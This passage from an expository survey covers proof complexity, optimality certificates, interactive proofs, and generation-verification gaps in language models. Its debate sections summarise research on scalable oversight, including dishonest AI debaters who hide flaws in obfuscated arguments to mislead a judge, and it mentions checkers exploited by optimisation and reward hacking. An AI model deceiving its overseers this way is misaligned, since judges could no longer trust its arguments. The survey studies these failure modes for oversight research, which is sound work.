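Rounding closes the gap. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 20, so x + y is at most 6⅔. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + y is at most 6. Then

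40x + 50y = 30(x + y) + 10(x + 2y) ≤ 180 + 100 = 280.

The new constraint x + y ≤ 6 is a *cutting plane*, which excludes the fractional optimum but no plan in whole tonnes. Václav Chvátal showed in 1973 that repeated rounding of this kind can prove the best bound for any integer program whose variables have limited ranges, though for some programs the number of steps is exponential.

### Cook and Reckhow's theorem

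A *tautology* is a formula that is true for every setting of its variables, such as "a or not a". Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a *proof system* as a polynomial-time algorithm A such that a formula f is a tautology exactly when A accepts (f, z) for some string z, which is the proof. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* points out that the definition puts no limit on the proof's length. A truth table counts as a proof, although for 100 variables it has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

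*The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) restates their theorem that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every tautology. If such a system exists, its short proofs are NP certificates for a coNP-complete problem, so NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has a short certificate, and the algorithm that checks those certificates is the required proof system.

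In the fallback construction, the fallback solution is optimal exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable, which means that its negation is a tautology. Any format for proving optimality in 0/1 programs is therefore also a format for proving tautologies. Proving that NP ≠ coNP would require showing that every possible format needs long proofs for some tautologies. *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) counts lower bounds for increasingly strong formats as partial progress towards that. Each of these bounds holds without any unproved assumption, but only for its own format.

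### Parcels of two kilograms

The most common way to solve integer programs is *branch and bound*. It first solves the problem with fractions allowed. If any values in the solution are fractional, it picks a variable and splits the problem into two cases, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, then splits these again as needed. It closes a case when even the fractional version has no solution, or none better than the best solution already found. The finished tree of cases is a proof of optimality.

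Robert Jeroslow showed in 1974 how badly this can go. Suppose a dispatcher has 101 parcels of 2 kilograms each and must make up a load of exactly 101 kilograms. A 1-kilogram sandbag is available for €1. With xᵢ = 1 for each parcel in the load and z = 1 for the sandbag, the problem is to

minimise z, subject to 2(x₁ + … + x₁₀₁) + z = 101.

Fifty parcels and the sandbag make a valid load. It is also the cheapest, since 2-kilogram parcels can't add up to an odd number of kilograms.

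Branch and bound doesn't use this argument. When fractions are allowed, loading half of every parcel gives 101 kilograms without the sandbag. After the dispatcher decides whether to load one parcel, fractions of the others can still bring the total to 101 kilograms. Branch and bound can close a case without the sandbag only once 51 parcels are in the load, which makes it too heavy, or 51 are left out, which makes it too light, so every such case needs at least 51 decisions. Hosseini (2026), in *U-Examples*, gives a lower bound of 2^((n+1)/2) − 1 cases for n parcels, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 101 parcels and 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 201.

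Jeroslow's example is hard for one proof format but trivial for others. According to the same survey, branching on the *number* of parcels ends the search at once, because the number is either at most 50 or at least 51, and neither case can give 101 kilograms without the sandbag. Cutting planes are just as quick, because dividing the equation by 2 and rounding gives the same two bounds.

Allowing better branches doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Gläser and Pfetsch (2023) proved in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* that some integer programs with a description of length L need about 2^(L^(1/12)) cases, even when the solver can branch on any weighted sum of the variables with whole-number weights. This grows faster than any polynomial, but very slowly at first. Ignoring constants, a description of a trillion symbols would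 need only about a thousand cases. For delivery rounds, *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) cites an instance that needs an exponentially large tree when the solver branches on one variable at a time, even if it can add cutting planes along the way.

### Stronger formats

| Proof format | What a step can do | A true statement that needs exponentially long proofs |
|---|---|---|
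| Branch and bound | fix one variable at 0 or 1 | 2-kilogram parcels can't weigh 101 kilograms |
| Resolution | combine two clauses into one | 101 vans don't fit in 100 garages |
| Cutting planes | add constraints and round | no network has both a clique of k people and a valid colouring with k − 1 colours |
| Resolution over parities | combine clauses built from statements that a sum is odd or even | the garage statement, with garage numbers in binary |
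| Frege | apply any ordinary rule of propositional logic | none known |

A resolution step takes two clauses such as "a or b" and "not a or c" and derives "b or c". Suppose there is one more van than there are garages, and each garage holds one van. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to show that the vans don't fit grows exponentially with the number of garages. Cutting planes need few steps because they allow counting. With 100 garages, for example, the vans need at least 101 places and the garages have at most 100. But Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that some other statements need exponentially many steps with cutting planes too.

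*Frege systems* correspond roughly to logic as textbooks present it. According to *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026), decades of research have produced no strong lower bound for them, although exponential bounds exist for versions that limit how deeply "and" and "or" can be nested. For more than thirty years, researchers could not extend those bounds to versions whose formulas can also count remainders, for example whether a sum is odd. AI has helped with the first steps towards doing so. In *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, Conneryd (2026) credits Braun with an AI-assisted proof of the bound for resolution over parities. Conneryd's own theorem, whose proof ChatGPT models mainly conceived, covers proofs whose formulas have two layers of gates. It shows that almost all random formulas with clauses of about log n variables are unsatisfiable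 but have no refutation of polynomial length in this format.

Even when a short proof exists, it may be hard to find. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller's 2019 proof that, unless P = NP, no program can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Given a formula φ, one can write a second formula stating that φ has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If φ is satisfiable, the second formula is false and has a short refutation. If φ is unsatisfiable, any refutation of the second formula is exponentially long. Running such a program on the second formula for a limited time would therefore reveal whether φ is satisfiable, which would imply P = NP.

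### A tour through 85,900 points

In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson published a tour of 49 American cities, with a proof of optimality that a reader could check by hand. The proof consisted of a linear program and a dual solution whose bound equalled the length of the tour. The University of Waterloo lists later records of 318 cities in 1980, 2,392 in 1987, 7,397 in 1994 and 85,900 points in 2006.

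Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) published a computer-checkable proof for the last of these in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*. The tour is 142,382,641 units long, and a heuristic program by Keld Helsgaun was the first to find one of that length. Proving it optimal took more than 136 years of processor time.

The proof starts with a linear program that has a variable for each possible leg and constraints that every tour satisfies. For example, a tour must enter and leave any group of points, so at least two of its legs cross the group's boundary. With 18,312 constraints like this, a dual solution shows that no tour is shorter than about 142,381,678 units. That leaves a gap of 963 units, or 0.0007%.

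Branching closes the gap by splitting the tours into separate cases. A tour crosses the boundary of any group of cities an even number of times, so each split separates the tours that cross a chosen group's boundary exactly twice from those that cross it at least four times. At the end of every branch, a dual solution proves a lower bound above 142,382,640. Since all distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than the one given, which has length 142,382,641.

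The certificate takes up 32.2 megabytes. Checking it took 569 hours on one processor, about 1/2,000 of the time the original computation took.

Apart from 24 minutes spent comparing the dual solution with all 3.7 billion possible legs, almost all the checking time went on 826 constraints that matched no known type and came without proofs. For each one, the checker solved a small travelling salesman problem to confirm that the constraint holds for every tour. Five other constraints would have taken more than 100 hours each, so the file includes proofs for them. Checking the tour took very little time, and confirming the bounds at the ends of the branches took 70 seconds. Applegate and colleagues note that storing more proofs would make the check much faster but the file much larger.

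The checker has 6,646 lines of code and doesn't use a linear programming solver. Solvers round their numbers, so a dual solution may be slightly wrong. The checker adjusts the dual solution until it satisfies every dual constraint exactly, which lowers the bound a little but makes it certain.

### Two petabytes for a line of colours

Proofs for satisfiability problems can be far longer. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 and fits in a kilobyte. The proof that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and his colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can regenerate the full proof, though this takes more computing.

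Heule then worked on a similar problem with five colours, in which no three numbers with a + b = c may share a colour. The largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured this way is 160. The solution is a list of 160 colours, and the proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The proof is still far shorter than a list of all 10¹¹² ways of colouring 161 numbers would be.

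Integer programming solvers can also record proofs. In the VIPR format, which Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy introduced in 2017, each line adds constraints together, rounds one or combines the results of two branches. The checker VeriPB accepts cutting-plane steps and also steps that introduce a new variable representing whether a constraint holds. Nobody has proved a strong lower bound on proof length for formats that allow such variables. When a solver's proof in one of these formats is enormous, a much shorter proof might exist, and the length may be due to how the solver reasons.

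Checking is sometimes only a few times faster than finding. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Strub, 2026) describes a checker for lists of all the corners of a polyhedron. It is typically 1.5 to more than 5 times as fast as a leading program that produces such lists. The checker has to read every corner, and the list can be huge. A cube in 30 dimensions has only 60 faces but about a billion corners.

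### Certificates for plans

A plan is itself proof that the goal can be reached, but proving that no plan exists, or that a given plan is optimal, requires a separate certificate. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed certificates of unsolvability from 2017 onwards. The first work on certifying optimality, in 2023, offered one method that could make the planning task exponentially larger and another that suited only some planners.

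Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, use a more general method. Take the plan "load, drive, unload" and suppose each action costs €1. To prove that no plan costs less than €3, the certificate describes a set of situations, each with the money spent so far:

- The parcel is at the depot, at any cost.
- The parcel is in the van at the depot, at a cost of at least €1.
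- The parcel is in the van at the shop, at a cost of at least €2.
- The parcel is at the shop, at a cost of at least €3.

The verifier checks that the set contains the starting situation, that no action leads out of the set, and that the set contains no situation in which the parcel has been delivered for less than €3. The set then contains every situation that a plan can reach, so no plan delivers the parcel for less than €3. The certificate expresses the set in *pseudo-Boolean* constraints, which are linear constraints on 0/1 variables, and includes a VeriPB-style proof of each of the three facts.

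Dold and colleagues show how A*, a standard search algorithm, can write such a certificate as it runs. This slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that certifying the estimates that guide the search also slows their computation by at most a constant factor. The verifier runs in time polynomial in the combined size of the task and the certificate.

Under that guarantee, checking can be fast relative to the length of the proof but slow relative to the size of the task. The certificate records every state that A* expands, and a task with 100 facts may have 2¹⁰⁰ states. A verifier that reads a million lines a second would need 4 × 10¹⁶ years to read a certificate of 2¹⁰⁰ lines. Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof system still allows such a certificate, because it measures the checker's time against the length of the proof, whereas NP requires proofs whose length is polynomial in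 the size of the task.

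## Checking with the help of interacting provers

Checking the two-petabyte colouring proof requires reading all of it. A verifier that can question the prover may need to read far less. If the verifier chooses its questions at random, a short conversation can make it almost certain of a claim that has no known short certificate. This doesn't contradict the certificate lemma, which covers only verifiers that never accept a false claim.

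### The sum-check protocol

Trying all four possible assignments shows that the formula "x₁ or x₂" has 3 satisfying assignments. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1989, lets a prover convince a verifier of the number of satisfying assignments without the verifier having to try every assignment.

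The two sides first turn the formula into a polynomial:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

This equals 1 for each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for the other one, so its four values add up to 3. Unlike the formula, it also has a value when x₁ is 5. All arithmetic is modulo 13, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 13.

1. The prover adds up g over both values of x₂ but leaves x₁ as an unknown X. The result is X + (X + 1 − X), and the prover sends it as X + 1.
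2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and checks that 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 12, say 5. Since X + 1 is then 6, the remaining claim is that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
4. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 − 4Y, and the verifier checks that 5 + 1 = 6.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's line gives 5 − 28 = −23, which is 3 modulo 13. The verifier works out g(5, 7) directly, also gets 3, and accepts.

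Suppose the prover claims that there are 4 satisfying assignments. It can't send X + 1, because the values of that line at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send a different line, such as 2X + 1, whose values are 1 and 3. Two different lines meet at most once, and these two meet at X = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover must defend another false claim. If the verifier picks 5, for example, the prover must show that the remaining sum is 11, when it is really 6. The next round works the same way, and then the verifier computes g itself. The verifier accepts the false count only if the prover is lucky in one of the two rounds, which has a probability of at most 2/13, or about 15%.

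Longer formulas give polynomials of higher degree. Katz notes in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so a false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than d points. With n variables and a prime p in place of 13, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most nd/p. For 100 variables and 300 clauses, d is at most 300. The prime must exceed 2¹⁰⁰ anyway for different counts to have different remainders, so the chance of error is below 1 in 10²⁵.

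The prover can also use the protocol to show that a count is zero. To prove that a 98-kilometre round is the shortest, the prover shows that a formula describing a shorter round has zero satisfying assignments. For a plan with random outcomes, the count gives the exact probability of success.

### One prover or several

According to Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22*, Lund and his colleagues announced their result on 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE on 26 December. Claims in PSPACE can alternate "there is" and "for all" many times. Shamir's protocol turns these into sums and products, and takes extra steps to stop the products from repeatedly doubling the polynomial's degree.

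A single prover can't help a verifier check problems outside PSPACE. An algorithm with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one at a time, and compute the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier.

Several provers can establish more than a single prover can if the verifier keeps them apart. They may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk to one another once the questions start. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that such provers can establish every claim in NEXP. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions so far, but two provers who may each face the same question have to give the same answer, so in effect they must answer from a proof they wrote in advance. The verifier can then spot-check that proof even if it is exponentially long.

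| Claim | Short certificate | One prover | Separated provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| This round is the shortest (coNP-complete) | only if NP = coNP | yes | yes |
| This plan succeeds more than half the time (PP-complete) | only if NP = PP | yes | yes |
| This grounded plan is the cheapest (PSPACE-complete) | only if NP = PSPACE | yes | yes |
| This move wins on an n × n chessboard (EXP-complete) | only if NP = EXP | only if PSPACE = EXP | yes |
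| This team has a good joint strategy (NEXP-complete) | no | only if PSPACE = NEXP | yes |
| This lifted plan is the cheapest (coNEXP-complete) | no | only if PSPACE = NEXP | only if NEXP = coNEXP |
| A plan exists for an unknown start (EXPSPACE-complete) | no | no | only if NEXP = EXPSPACE |

### What the prover has to do

The prover has to do more work so that the verifier can do less. MIT's *The power of interactive proof systems* gives the sum-check prover's running time, which is proportional to m × 2ᵐ for m variables that are each 0 or 1. For 100 variables, that is about 10³² evaluations of the polynomial.

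No protocol can let the honest prover run in polynomial time for every shortest round, unless NP is contained in BPP. If the prover could, the clerk could run the prover's program and carry out both sides of the conversation alone, which would be a fast randomised check of optimality. Giving the prover a short hint wouldn't help either. If it did, the hint would be a short certificate that the clerk could check with a randomised algorithm, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

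Proving a claim this way may even take more computation than finding out whether it is true. The program that proved the 85,900-point tour optimal used bounds to rule out enormous numbers of tours at once. The standard sum-check prover adds up a value for every assignment, including those that a good bound would rule out.

### Doubly efficient proofs

In a *doubly efficient* proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs even faster. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced these proofs in 2008 for tasks that a computer can already solve. For example, a customer might pay a company to compute shortest routes in a huge road network and want to check the results without repeating the work.

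The protocol treats the computation as a circuit whose gates form layers. The prover runs the circuit and states the output. A sum-check then reduces the claim about the top layer to a claim about the layer below, at a random point, and further sum-checks continue down to the input, which the verifier has. The prover does only modestly more work than is needed to run the circuit. If the circuit has few layers, the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the size of the input.

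The method needs a precise description of the computation, which is unavailable when a task depends on human judgement. An expert can say whether a contract clause is acceptable, but not what the verdict would be if a fact coded as 0 or 1 had the value 5. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary black box, so they make two provers compete instead.

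### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for different answers before a human judge. The hope is that an opponent will point out any lie, so the judge has to settle only one small question.

Two debaters can help a judge check a count of primes. There are 6 primes up to 16, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 7. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The other debater, Bob, disputes the second figure. Alice splits it into 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second figure. After two more rounds, Alice is defending the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. A debate about the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ would take just over 330 halvings.

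Irving and his co-authors prove that debate can settle every question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. One debater, Alice, makes the "there is" choices, and the other, Bob, makes the "for all" choices. Unlike Shamir's protocol, debate still works if the judge is a black box. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power. With real debaters, the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors treat as an empirical question. In a small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

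The judge needs to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit and Bob names one that is wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob named and 3 more to check it. The paper proves that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for any problem that a polynomial-length debate can decide. It, too, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

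### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that human debaters often couldn't find the error in an opponent's argument. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this "obfuscated argument" problem.

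Factoring gives an example. Let x be the product of two secret 150-digit primes. Alice says that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, can run a fast test showing that x is composite, so they know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob guesses a range each time and Alice divides it into ten more, his chance of reaching a factor is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

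The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a bad step, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs roughly T log T time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who disagree. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a review of caffeine research and says there is a three-quarters chance that a rater would call its method flawed. If Bob disputes this, the protocol has a sample of raters judge the method. The number of raters needed depends on how much a small change in such probabilities could affect the final answer.

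The drawback is that Alice has to write a complete argument. For the colouring problem, she would still have to produce a two-petabyte argument, although the judge would read only one disputed line.

### Probabilities instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require the complete argument. Alice divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the error.

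If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little from hiding the flaw. The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, there are estimates that keep her expected reward low if she often answers wrongly. Bob can compute them with limited extra work, but that work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step must have only a few. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one.

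An honest Alice can be sure of her reward only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. (A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition that affected the main theorem.) For example, if a conclusion holds when most studies support it, and two-thirds do, then ρ = 4, whereas a conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q.

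*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, and it works for every question. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, which needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a 26% chance of catching her by picking one at random, even if he doesn't know which are false. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

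After d levels of such arguments, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates will usually expose a lie. The full tree would have nearly ten billion (99⁵) claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol needs at least about ρᵈ judgements if the judge is a black box.

An optimality claim such as "No round is shorter than 98 kilometres" divides naturally into one claim for each possible next stop, and all of these must be true. For an argument of this form, ρ = q, so the protocol saves no work compared with checking the whole tree. The sum-check protocol avoids this limit because it uses the formula itself instead of treating the judge as a black box, but its prover may need exponential time. For mathematical subclaims, the 2025 paper suggests that debaters could supply machine-checkable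 proofs.

### Without an opponent, and in practice

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and return to a single prover. They cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system can work for every computation that uses a black box. If a computation relies on 10,000 judgements and one error can change the answer, the verifier has to check them all. But if the answer survives errors in 1% of them, the verifier needs to check only on the order of 100 under one of the new protocols, which is secure against provers limited to polynomial time.

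Training adds another difficulty, because debaters may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, construct cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that, for any constant d, there are cases where a learner with a perfect judge would make only d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts from the judge can force any learner to make a number proportional to dk.

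Experiments with language models give mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with a single adviser on code and logic tasks. Debate helped in three of five model pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

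Rebuttals did help in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train a model. With a weaker judge, letting the first debater reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge reached without the reply. People may also make better use of a debate than weak models do, according to the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

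## Generation and verification in language models

Complexity theory measures the gap between producing and checking solutions as a difference in the computational resources that the best possible algorithms need, on inputs of every size. An experiment with a language model tests one fixed system, whose checks are sometimes wrong, on a limited set of questions. The generation-verification gap in such an experiment is a difference between scores.

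### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2024. They had a model answer each question 128 times and rate its own answers, and then kept the answers with high ratings. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f, filtered by g) − J(f),

where f is the model that answers, g is the model that rates the answers, and J is the average accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 50 answers, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points. The *relative* gap divides this by the 60 points of possible improvement, which gives one third.

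On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from rating their own answers, even though some of the answers were right. When the models had to explain each rating, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train them. When one model rated another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger rater and narrowed with a stronger answerer, because the stronger answerer's mistakes were harder to spot.

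The Qwen-2 family of models also attempted trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles:

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Only the largest of the models gained from checking sudoku solutions. Solving sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-hard, while checking a completed grid is easy. This is no reason to expect every model to gain here, because NP-hardness doesn't apply to a set of 288 puzzles, all 4 × 4, whose answers a program could store in a table. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen people check mathematics during training but had rarely seen anyone check a sudoku.

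A model can also train on the answers it kept and repeat the process. On mathematics problems, this helped for only two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

### Facts

On trivia, Song and colleagues found almost no gap between generation and verification. They had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. Davidson and colleagues, using a different measure, found a gap for facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and asked the models both to state each fact and to judge proposed answers. The models learned to judge answers before they learned to state the facts. Further training on unrelated facts impaired their ability to state the facts much more than their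 ability to judge answers. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but accepted both old and new answers as correct.

They also asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It stated the right score about 50% of the time. When it had to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average accuracy of 84%.

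The 50% and the 84% aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right but almost never gets a basketball score right. A fairer comparison is with a checker that accepts a score only if it matches the one it recalls. If its recall is right half the time, it accepts half of the correct scores and rejects nearly all of the incorrect ones, for an average of about 75%. GPT 5.4 therefore had some knowledge that it could use only for checking, but the gap is closer to 9 points than to 34.

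This gap has no counterpart in complexity theory. A computer takes about as long to look up a stored score and print it as to look it up and compare it with another.

### Why checking helps in training

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The direct method makes the preferred answers more likely. A two-stage method first trains a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes new answers and learns from the reward model's ratings through *reinforcement learning*. The second stage adds no information about what people want, yet the two-stage method usually works better. Swamy and colleagues compared the methods on writing summaries, using the same human choices for both, and found that the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

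Their explanation is that checking can be simpler to learn than producing. A learner can recognise a good path through a maze by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must learn which way to turn at every junction. The two-stage method finds a simple rule for judging answers and then searches only among models that do well by such a rule. A reward model much smaller than the language model worked almost as well as one of equal size, which supports this explanation.

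Swamy and colleagues then tried two tasks where checking a summary should be no simpler than writing one. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the advantage of the two-stage method shrank to about 1 point. In the second, a summary's score depended on how many words it shared, in order, with one particular human summary. A checker has to know the human summary, and any system that knows the human summary can copy it. The two-stage method gave no advantage on this task, although the scores still had room to improve.

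In this explanation, "simple" and "hard" refer to how many examples a learner needs. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data, so it isn't the kind of gap that P ≠ NP would imply.

### Verifier's law

Wei's broader claim, which he calls *verifier's law*, is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

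His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But he points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check. The law's phrase "possible to solve" also has to mean possible in a practical amount of time. Anyone can check the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, and an exhaustive search would eventually find them. But if factoring has no fast algorithm, no amount of training will produce a model that can factor every such number.

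One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, a problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. A computer can quickly check that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so the system can keep looking for smaller ones. None of the five properties requires a way to tell that no smaller hexagon exists. The law is about finding better solutions, and a system could find the best arrangement without anyone being able to confirm that it is the best.

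The law also assumes a check that an optimiser can't exploit. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show what can happen when the check is exploitable. They generated small programs meant to reproduce the outputs of a hidden program, and scored each one by the fraction of eight test inputs on which it succeeded. A random program scored 0.079 on average. Running 2,048 programs and keeping the best raised the score to 0.831. They also tried a learned checker that used only a program's length and the symbols and pairs of symbols it contained. This checker did best with about 512 candidates. With 2,048, its choices scored only 0.104, because a larger pool contains more incorrect programs that the checker rates highly. In a second test, with about ten billion possible programs, the learned checker's results levelled off instead of falling.

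### Models as checkers of plans

In early 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could improve its solutions by criticising them. One task was to combine four numbers to make 24, and another was to colour a small network. The others were to plan how to restack blocks, once in plain terms and once with the names of the actions disguised. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each way:

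| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks, up to 15 rounds | A program checks and names the first error | 25 separate attempts, checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Disguised blocks | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Checking a graph colouring takes one pass over the edges, but GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It judged 72.4% of all the colourings correctly, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every one. Stechly and colleagues argue that a task's complexity should not affect a system that mainly retrieves things similar to its training data.

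Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got much better results with models from October 2024 in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Their prompt gave the model the preconditions and effects of every action and told it to check the actions in order, writing down the state after each. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. When the model checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, it did nearly as well as with a conventional plan checker. The gains were smaller on harder delivery problems, where the success rate rose from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller model Gemma 2 didn't improve on the block problems.

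The instructions in this prompt amount to the polynomial-time algorithm for checking a plan. An easy check seems to help a model only if the model carries out the steps.

### Can a model tell whether a plan is the best?

Both studies tested only whether a plan or solution was valid. Showing that a solution is optimal also requires ruling out every better alternative, and showing that a task has no plan requires ruling out every possible plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among its fifty. It tested four models with several prompting methods, and the best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write out a whole plan. But the systems recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time, and they almost never called a solvable task unsolvable.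 At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and old by October 2026, so stronger models may do better.

When the systems had to act one step at a time, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, they solved at most 40% of the solvable tasks. Acting step by step didn't make the tasks inherently harder, because the systems could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. Most of the time they didn't look at the current state before acting.

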